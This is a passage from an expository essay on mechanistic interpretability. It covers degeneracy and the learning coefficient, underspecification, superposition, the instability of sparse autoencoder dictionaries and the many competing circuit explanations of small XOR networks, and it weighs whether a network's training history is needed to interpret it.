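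For a degenerate example, return to the network $f(x; a, b) = abx$ and train it to give 0 for the input 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2b^2$. Constant factors don't affect the coefficient, so we can use $K = a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. These settings form a cross. If both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, then $K < \varepsilon$ means that $|ab| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For positive $a$ up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, any $b$ will do, and for larger $a$, $b$ must lie within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/a$ of zero. Adding up the four quarters of the square gives

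$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1} \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}\, da\right) = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The second term dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $m = 2$.

Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the area of the region around the cross shrinks only from 1.32 to 0.22, a factor of about six. If $b$ had no effect, so that $K = a^2$, the region would be a strip and would shrink by a factor of ten. The strip also has $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, but with $m = 1$. The cross has a multiplicity of 2 because of the extra area near its centre, where the two lines of perfect settings meet.

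Since $\lambda = d/2$ in a regular model, $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters. The network trained to output 0 has two weights but only one effective parameter. For large networks, researchers use the local learning coefficient, which applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one weight setting. They can estimate it repeatedly during training.

Bushnaq and colleagues adapt the coefficient for interpretability by measuring it at a chosen value of $\varepsilon$ instead of in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, because real networks contain noise not worth interpreting. Their example is a single weight with loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. If $c = 0.1$, the two terms are equal at $w = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.0002. The coefficient is close to $\tfrac{1}{4}$ at losses well above that and close to $\tfrac{1}{2}$ at losses well below it. How degenerate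 a network is therefore depends partly on how large a difference the researcher is willing to ignore. The coefficient also measures only the amount of freedom. It is the same for $K = a^2$ and $K = b^2$, although the weight that has no effect is different in each.

### Watanabe on checking the parameters

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different probabilities. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, connects this with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to work as their designers intend. Many classical models are identifiable, so each parameter has a definite role, and we can find out why the model gives a certain answer by checking the parameters. The role of a parameter in a neural network is not unique, and Watanabe concludes that we cannot tell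 from the parameters whether the model's learning follows the designer's intention.

Merging all the settings that compute the same function leaves exactly one merged setting for each function. But Watanabe argues that this doesn't make the parameters understandable near a singularity, such as the centre of the cross, because the merged space there generally has infinitely many dimensions.

A network with a single tanh neuron, $f(x; a, b) = a\tanh(bx)$, computes the zero function whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so all these settings correspond to a single point in function space. Raising $a$ slightly above zero adds a small multiple of $\tanh(x)$ if $b = 1$, of $\tanh(2x)$ if $b = 2$, and so on. None of these curves is a finite linear combination of the others, so infinitely many independent directions lead out of that point, even though the network has only two weights.

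This is a good argument against reading a network's weights one at a time, like the coefficients of a simple regression, but a weaker one about hidden departures from the designer's intention. Equivalent settings give the same output for every input, so either all of them behave as the designer wanted or none of them do. The infinite dimension is an obstacle to finding good coordinates for every function near the singularity, but understanding one network, or comparing two, doesn't require such coordinates. Watanabe lists the sudden jumps that learning can make as a further problem, because they make it hard to tell whether training has gone wrong. He doesn't present training history as the solution.

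### Equal loss and different behaviour

Two networks can have the same loss on their training data and still compute different functions. They may make different mistakes that average to the same loss, or they may agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data doesn't single out one solution. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives an example. Between $-1$ and 1, $|x|$ is identical to a triangle wave that repeats every two units, but at $x = 2$, $|x|$ is 2 and the wave is 0.

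Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that underspecification is a central problem for AI safety. Most alignment methods change what a model trains on, for example by adding carefully chosen examples or people's judgements of its answers, so developers control its internal structure only indirectly. Several solutions may fit the data equally well but generalize differently, which the paper attributes to different internal algorithms and representations. The researchers conclude that good results in training and testing can't assure safety in new situations, and that the field needs to understand how data shapes structure and how structure shapes generalization. They add that even data with a unique best solution may not be enough, because training might settle on a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss.

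They answer two objections. The first is that alignment has managed so far with trial and error. They reply that early engineers also built steam engines by tinkering, but needed a theory of heat once higher pressures and temperatures led to accidents. The second is that the internals of large models may be too complicated to understand. They admit that it may not be possible to understand models as well as safety requires, but they think interpretability research has already disproved the extreme form of this pessimism.

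Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote Watanabe's statement about the designer's intention to support their case about underspecification, but Watanabe's problem is a different one. It concerns different weights that produce the same output on every input, which casts doubt on inspecting parameters. Underspecified networks produce different outputs on some inputs, but their performance on familiar inputs doesn't distinguish them, which is a reason to inspect their internals.

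Underspecification also concerns what the training data leave undetermined about the weights, and training has settled that by the time a researcher receives the network. Anyone who has the weights can run the network at $x = 2$ and see whether it gives 2 or 0. With a language model it's much harder to know which inputs to try, and an account of the internals could suggest some. That is a good reason to want the right decomposition, but it doesn't follow that the evidence for one has to come from checkpoints.

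### Two networks that draw the same skull

A more troubling case would be two networks that give the same output for every input but work in different ways. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found an example in Picbreeder, a former website where users bred pictures by choosing one or more from a set of 15 as parents of the next generation. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every pixel, and researchers can display each hidden neuron's activations in the same way.

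One of the networks that users bred draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as a series of ordinary layers that carry out the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks draw skulls that look the same, but their neurons produce different patterns. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the output.

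The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, whereas in the trained network the changes only distorted the picture. The researchers call the bred network's organization unified and factored because it encodes a regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. They call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled, and suspect that large language models have a similar problem.

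Reordering and rescaling neurons can't account for the difference, because they would change only the position and scale of each neuron's picture. The same orderly features might, however, exist in the trained network as mixtures of neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by displaying the mixtures along which activations varied most, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, which makes this explanation less plausible, although some less obvious mixture might be orderly.

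They attribute the difference partly to history. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first and something like a face came next, and the skull inherited both, while gradient descent trained a network on the skull directly. But the two searches differed in many other ways. Picbreeder had no fixed target, people chose the parents, and networks started small and grew, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of order. There is also evidence that a network can have regular internals without such a history. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to train networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. For some networks, they added a penalty that favoured activations a second network could easily compress. The penalty barely changed the butterflies, but it made the neurons follow the butterfly's regularities much better.

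The most important point for the underdetermination argument is that the researchers found the difference by looking at the activations and changing the weights of finished networks. The breeding record may explain why one skull network is neatly organized inside, but nobody needs the record to see that organization.

Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull study, have since found another test that separates networks with matching outputs, using their finished weights and no training history. They took hand-built networks that compute $|x|$ with built-in symmetry and compared them to networks that had learned the function from examples. They retrained both on positive inputs only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original one, repeated this many times, and then tested both on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and so did Picbreeder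 networks in a similar test with images. The advantage depends on the new task suiting the network's structure, and too large a change of slope can destroy it.

Training may also produce much less variety than the number of equivalent weight settings suggests. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. In these networks, the random choice of training batches acts like an extra penalty on large gradients. At the minimum of the penalized loss, any two such networks have the same representation apart from rotation and scaling, even if their architectures differ. Nonlinear networks may not behave as neatly, but the theorem shows that training can reliably select essentially one representation even when a great many weight settings are equivalent.

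### Removing the redundancy without a training record

We can often compute and remove these redundancies, so they don't by themselves show that we need the training history. To undo rescaling in a ReLU layer, we can divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its incoming weight vector, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. To undo reordering, we can sort the neurons by any fixed rule. For an attention head, we can work with $W_Q^\top W_K$ instead of the separate matrices. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses this product to predict what a head specializes in, without running the model on data. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats the value and output matrices similarly, but cautions that training an unrestricted matrix in place of their product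 would give a different family of models, which matters for training but not for interpreting a finished head.

Other degeneracy depends on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of it:

- **Redundant activations.** If one neuron's activation equals the sum of two others on every training example, the next layer can get the same information from either source. Each neuron in the next layer then has one free direction in its incoming weights, so a next layer of 100 neurons has 100.
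- **Redundant gradients.** If the output depends on two neurons only through the sum of their inputs, we can change the weights that affect only the difference, at least to a first approximation.
- **Synchronized neurons.** If several ReLU neurons switch on and off on the same examples, that part of the layer behaves like a linear one, and we can mix the neurons without changing the output. Three such neurons can have nine free directions, compared with the three they would have from rescaling alone.

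Finding all this requires the weights and the data, but no checkpoints. Bushnaq and colleagues also replace the training loss with a "behavioural loss", which measures how much a change in the weights changes the network's current outputs on the data. It distinguishes networks that have the same average loss but make different mistakes, and it applies even to a network whose training stopped before the loss reached a minimum.

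Data-dependent redundancy may disappear on unfamiliar inputs, however. A neuron that equalled the sum of two others on the training data may no longer do so, and a weight that made no difference may start to matter. A researcher who discards such weights could therefore lose some of the behaviour that makes underspecification worrying. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that weight decay tends to push weights with no effect on the training outputs towards zero, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

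They proposed an "interaction basis", a set of directions for each layer's activations that is free of the redundancies in activations and gradients. Much the same team tested a version of it in *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024). The method first uses principal component analysis to drop directions along which a layer's activations barely vary. It then uses gradients to drop directions that don't affect the next layer, and rotates the rest so that each should interact with as few directions in the next layer as possible.

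The method helped with small networks. In five trained on modular addition, it left only three irrelevant features in the middle layer, while principal component analysis alone left about 14. In small image classifiers, it found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles nearly as well as the full network. When the researchers corrected this direction using the true label, one classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood the direction.

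The method did not work well on language models. In GPT-2 small, the four most important directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others the researchers examined were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis. They also found no evidence of separate modules. They suspect the cause was their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If they are right, the problem was overlapping features, which removing redundant weights could not have fixed.

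Premise 1 therefore implies that a decomposition of a network shouldn't depend on choices, such as the coordinates inside a query vector, that can change while the computation stays the same. The skull networks also show that matching outputs are weak evidence of matching mechanisms. Neither conclusion requires checkpoints. The case for checkpoints depends on finding rival decompositions that still conflict after researchers have removed the redundancy, and overlapping features are a more promising place to look for those.

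## More features than neurons

Even after researchers remove the redundancy in a network's weights, its activations may fit several lists of features. Elhage and colleagues set out the best-known reason in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On their superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restate in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because only a few of them are active at once. Each feature $j$ has a direction $f_j$, and an activation is a sum

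$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

in which most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero.

The claim that a layer has more features than neurons is stronger than premise 2, which is only that several features share the same neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, one in the direction $(1, 1)$ and the other in the direction $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but anyone who knows the directions can compute the features' strengths exactly. Given the directions, the strengths become ambiguous only when there are more features than dimensions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats superposition as a property of a whole layer rather than of single neurons.

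### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the results are $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0, so the estimate for each active feature is half its true strength.

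Errors therefore occur only when features coincide. If each feature is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on a fraction $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 0.01$ that is about 0.03% of inputs. A network with one neuron for each of two features and none for the third would make errors on 1% of inputs. At $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both networks make errors on half of inputs, so superposition no longer has this advantage. Features also interfere less in higher dimensions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.1, compared with 0.5 here.

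The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths doesn't change the activation. The strengths $(1, 1, 0)$, $(2, 2, 1)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ all give

$$x = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If we assume that strengths are never negative, we can rule out $(0, 0, -1)$, but infinitely many other answers remain. If we allow negative strengths and assume instead that as few features as possible are active, the answer is $(0, 0, -1)$. We need both assumptions to get $(1, 1, 0)$.

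That answer would still be wrong if earlier layers had contributed strengths of 2, 2 and 1. But later layers that receive only $x$ must respond identically to $(2, 2, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. To find out which occurred, one can look at the input and at what the earlier layers added.

The list of directions, which we have assumed so far, is also uncertain. If the features had the opposite directions, $-f_1$, $-f_2$ and $-f_3$, the same activation would be a single feature with strength 1. We can't determine which list is right from one activation, but we might be able to from many. If nearly all of them lie along $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_3$, the original list needs one active feature to describe each of these, while the opposite list needs two. If they are spread evenly around the circle, the two lists describe them equally sparsely. A list of all six directions would never need more active features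 than either, whatever the data, so a sparser description isn't by itself evidence that the network has more features.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimizes

A sparse autoencoder looks for the list and the strengths at the same time. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. In its standard form, an encoder turns each activation into strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

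$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The squared error penalizes poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The popular TopK version drops the sum and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually fixed at length 1, are the learned directions. They form a dictionary, and the dispute is about whether its entries are the network's features.

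This loss can favour the wrong dictionary even when the right one reconstructs every activation perfectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty with six entries is $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" entry has strength $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder therefore reaches a lower loss by learning combinations, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

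Real dictionaries have related problems. In feature splitting, a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. One entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. In feature absorption, a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of an entry for words starting with L that may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. Using one entry instead of two is sparser, but the general entry's label no longer accurately describes when it activates.

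### Different dictionaries for the same network

Paulo and Belrose tested whether autoencoders at least find the same dictionary each time. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the entries one to one so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (The cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees.)

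Only 42% of the entries were shared. In a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a run's entries appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder will therefore probably miss some interpretable entries.

Earlier work had found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its results were robust across two seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the data sample. Paulo and Belrose attribute the greater agreement in earlier work partly to smaller dictionaries and to the standard ReLU design, which they also found more stable than TopK.

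Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary instead. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding an entry reduced the reconstruction error, it held information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

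To test whether entries in large dictionaries are basic units, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It described each direction as a sum of about four parts from a list of 2,304. An "Einstein" entry broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given a set of parts and five candidate entries, a language model picked the matching entry 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of a smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2. However, they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The researchers conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and leave open whether such a list exists.

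### Interpretable features in a random network

Dictionary entries may be easy to interpret even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of them. They made some of the random versions by replacing each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and also used the public checkpoint from step 0, before any training. A language model described what activated each of 100 entries per autoencoder, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activated the entry.

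In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random representation scored near chance. One explanation is that text has sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. If the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ is a sparse list of strengths, multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has new directions but the same sparse strengths.

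The simplest way to use a network's training history is to compare the trained network with its starting point. This experiment shows that the comparison is useful, because a high interpretability score doesn't show that training created the structure behind it. But the comparison hardly requires a training record. By several measures, the networks with newly randomized weights resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 checkpoint did, probably because they kept the overall scale of the trained weights. That made them the more demanding control, and anyone with the final weights can make them.

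The result of the comparison also depends on the measure. Heap and colleagues found a clear difference when they counted how many different tokens activated each entry. In trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. This indicates that training produced more abstract entries, but it doesn't establish which of two dictionaries for the trained network is right. A feature present at the start may also still matter at the end, because training may have built later computations on it.

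### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse data can sometimes have only one possible dictionary, even with superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theorem about when this happens. The theorem relies on the spark condition, which requires that two different sets of strengths, each with at most $k$ active features, never produce the same activation. The three directions at 120 degrees satisfy this for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, since the strengths $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$ produce the same activation. The condition can hold only if $k$ is at most half the number of dimensions.

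Suppose that two dictionaries of the same size $d$ meet this condition, and that both reproduce the data exactly with at most $k$ active entries each time. If the data include a suitable set of

$$k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples, the theorem says that the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their entries.

For 16 features with 3 active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000 synthetic examples of this kind, in 8 dimensions, and their TopK autoencoders recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. But for a dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active, the formula gives more than $10^{190}$ examples, which no training set could contain. The theorem also requires exact reconstruction, which autoencoders on language models don't achieve, so it can't guarantee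 that their dictionaries are unique.

Song and colleagues nevertheless found that language model dictionaries can be fairly consistent. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and chose the settings that gave the most agreement across three runs. The average similarity of paired entries was 0.80 overall, 0.96 for the most frequently active entries and 0.51 for the rarest. These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because average similarity is a more lenient measure than a threshold on both encoder and decoder, and the dictionaries were half the size of Paulo and Belrose's. But they show that some of the instability comes from the choice of method.

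Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even a stable dictionary may not determine how strongly each feature is active. If a dictionary contains four directions in one plane, any activation in that plane can be written as a weighted sum of either the first two or the last two. Two encoders can then use the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different features.

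They prove that both the dictionary and the strengths are nearly unique under weaker conditions than exact reconstruction:

- The reconstruction error is low on almost all inputs.
- Entries active on any two typical inputs are close to perpendicular as a group.
- Features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so no two always appear together.
- For each combination of active features, the strengths vary enough.

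While checking the proof with the software Lean, the researchers found that their original version of the last condition was too weak, so they replaced it.

Language probably violates the condition on combinations. The word "lion" always starts with L, so a feature for "lion" never occurs without the property that an initial-L feature would represent. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases of absorption. Current autoencoders meet the first two conditions only approximately.

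Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to suit the theorem. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for entries that are active together but far from perpendicular, and gave the encoder several steps to compute the strengths. On synthetic data with random directions, two runs then had almost identical sets of active entries. On Pythia, the overlap between the active sets was 0.40 for ordinary TopK, 0.63 with negative strengths alone and 0.38 with all three changes. The last version had the lowest reconstruction error even though it had the least overlap. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but they acknowledge that the dictionaries may have been too small.

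In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when a network would represent the variables underlying its data as directions. They study classifiers in which the label probabilities depend on hidden variables through a linear formula. If the representation has at least as many dimensions as that formula needs, the best possible network represents the relevant variables linearly. If the variables are also sparse and the formula meets the spark condition, sparse methods can recover each of them. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and no list of fixed directions fully describes it.

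Predicting the next token is also a classification task, but it's unclear how many independent variables it requires or whether large models have enough dimensions for them. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible network. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that their assumptions rarely hold exactly, and that it may be a philosophical question whether real data come from a true sparse process.

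### Instability in the network or in the tool

When two autoencoders trained on the same network learn different dictionaries of features, the immediate cause is the autoencoders, because the network is the same. The underlying reason might be that one dictionary fits the activations best and the autoencoders don't both find it, or that no single dictionary fits best.

Tests on synthetic data, where the true features are known, show that autoencoders can fail to find them. Korznikov and colleagues built activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Disagreement between runs can also exaggerate how far the learned features are from the true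 ones. When Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 dictionary entries for 80 true features, the learned dictionaries had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other, because each run used the spare entries differently.

In real networks, much of the disagreement between runs concerns entries that matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About half the entries reappeared in nearly every run and about a tenth in almost none. The unstable entries tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable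 entries are active less often. Training on more data reduced the share of unstable entries, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Although the directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case, a researcher can report the plane without choosing directions within it. Features that share a plane may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

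Stability also distinguishes trained from random networks, at least for GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable entries disappeared when they randomized the model's weights, although entries from the randomized model could still get high interpretability scores. Repeating the analysis of the finished network therefore revealed a difference that the usual scores did not show, and it required no earlier checkpoints.

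Different runs can agree on a wrong dictionary. An autoencoder that always learns combinations could find the same nine coloured shapes every time, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the standard ReLU design had almost no unstable entries, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK at similar sparsity. Standard tests may also fail to detect a bad dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions within about 37 degrees of their random starting values, and it performed nearly as well as an unrestricted one on tests of interpretability and of editing a model's behaviour.

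More specific experiments on the network may help. Let $F(x)$ be some measure of its output when a layer has activation $x$, and let $b$ and $s$ be the directions for "blue" and "square". A researcher can compute

$$F(x + b + s) - F(x + b) - F(x + s) + F(x)$$

If later layers respond to colour and shape independently, this value is zero. A large value would show that the combination has an effect of its own, though later layers might create that effect from separate features. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a dictionary entry is necessary for its associated behaviour, whether activating it is sufficient to produce that behaviour, and whether its effects are specific to the concept. They also advise treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the network's true features.

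Disagreement between autoencoders is therefore weak support for premise 3, because two dictionaries that reconstruct activations equally well may still predict different results for such experiments. Rival accounts of the same network would support the premise better if they had passed demanding tests and still contradicted each other.

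## Several circuits and algorithms that fit one network

Researchers can test premise 3 more directly on very small networks, by listing the possible explanations and checking each one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks trained to compute logic gates.

### Counting the explanations of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways of looking for a mechanism. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start from a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results.

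A circuit has to reproduce the network's outputs on its own. Researchers delete everything outside it, run the rest on a set of $n$ inputs, and compute

$$\text{circuit error} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs on which circuit and network agree}}{n}$$

A perfect circuit has an error of 0. To interpret such a circuit, Méloux and colleagues chose a threshold for each neuron and counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. They then looked for a logic gate that always produced the neuron's value from the values of its inputs.

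Researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by intervening on both. Suppose the algorithm computes exclusive-or (XOR) by working out "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 if both are true. On the inputs (0, 1) it outputs 1, but if we replace the result for "at least one" with the result from (0, 0), it outputs 0. If the network implements this algorithm, its output on (0, 1) should also change from 1 to 0 when we give the neurons that supposedly carry this result their activations from (0, 0). The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network agree after such a swap.

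The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on XOR. It contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The researchers tested only two algorithms by intervention. Both aligned perfectly with the network, and there were 159 different ways to place them in it, even after the researchers excluded redundant ones.

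As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits and any gate that might be spread over several neurons.

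When the researchers trained networks of the same size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they increased the gates from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. They had expected a fall because a network with more tasks should have less spare capacity for each. Language models perform many tasks, so they might also have fewer competing explanations, but they have far more neurons.

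Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, followed by a few very small layers. The small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least as many. The researchers accept that large language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

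### Two interpretations worked out by hand

Many of these explanations conflict less than one would expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a circuit from another XOR network, with two neurons in each hidden layer. Two of these interpretations agree that, in the first layer, neuron $P$ computes "not both inputs are 1" and neuron $Q$ computes "neither input is 1". They disagree about which neuron in the second layer, $U$ or $V$, determines the output.

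| Inputs | $P$ | $Q$ | $U$ = "if $P$ then $Q$" | Output = not $U$ | $V$ = "$P$ and not $Q$" | Output = $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the $U$ interpretation, the output is the opposite of $U$ and $V$ has no influence, while in the $V$ interpretation, the output copies $V$ and $U$ has no influence. Both give XOR for every input. The interpretations also use different thresholds. The activation of $U$ has three levels, lowest when the inputs differ and highest when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.151, $U$ computes "if $P$ then $Q$", but with a threshold of 0.397 it computes "not $P$", as in the $V$ interpretation.

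Running the network on (0, 1) while patching in $V$'s activation from (1, 1) would separate the $U$ and $V$ interpretations. The output should stay at 1 under the $U$ interpretation and drop to 0 under the $V$ interpretation, so at least one of them must fail. The test that both passed uses only ordinary runs of the network. Some of the 24 interpretations differ even less, because they differ only in the output they predict when $U$ and $V$ are both 0, which no input produces. The total of 45,500 is therefore partly due to a weak test, and more experiments on the finished network would reduce it.

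The 159 placements are harder to dismiss, since they passed a test by intervention. Even so, some explanations of this kind may differ only in their labels. In the network with the 24 interpretations, four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR aligned perfectly. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Other placements differ in more than labels, because they locate "at least one" in different neurons. The test swaps one intermediate result at a time, so swapping several together might rule some of them out.

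Méloux and colleagues also asked whether better training would leave fewer explanations. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations. They conclude that training conditions may reduce the number of explanations but are unlikely to leave only one. They compared kinds of training, and did not test whether one could use the record of a particular run to identify the right explanation of that network.

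### Different circuits in language models

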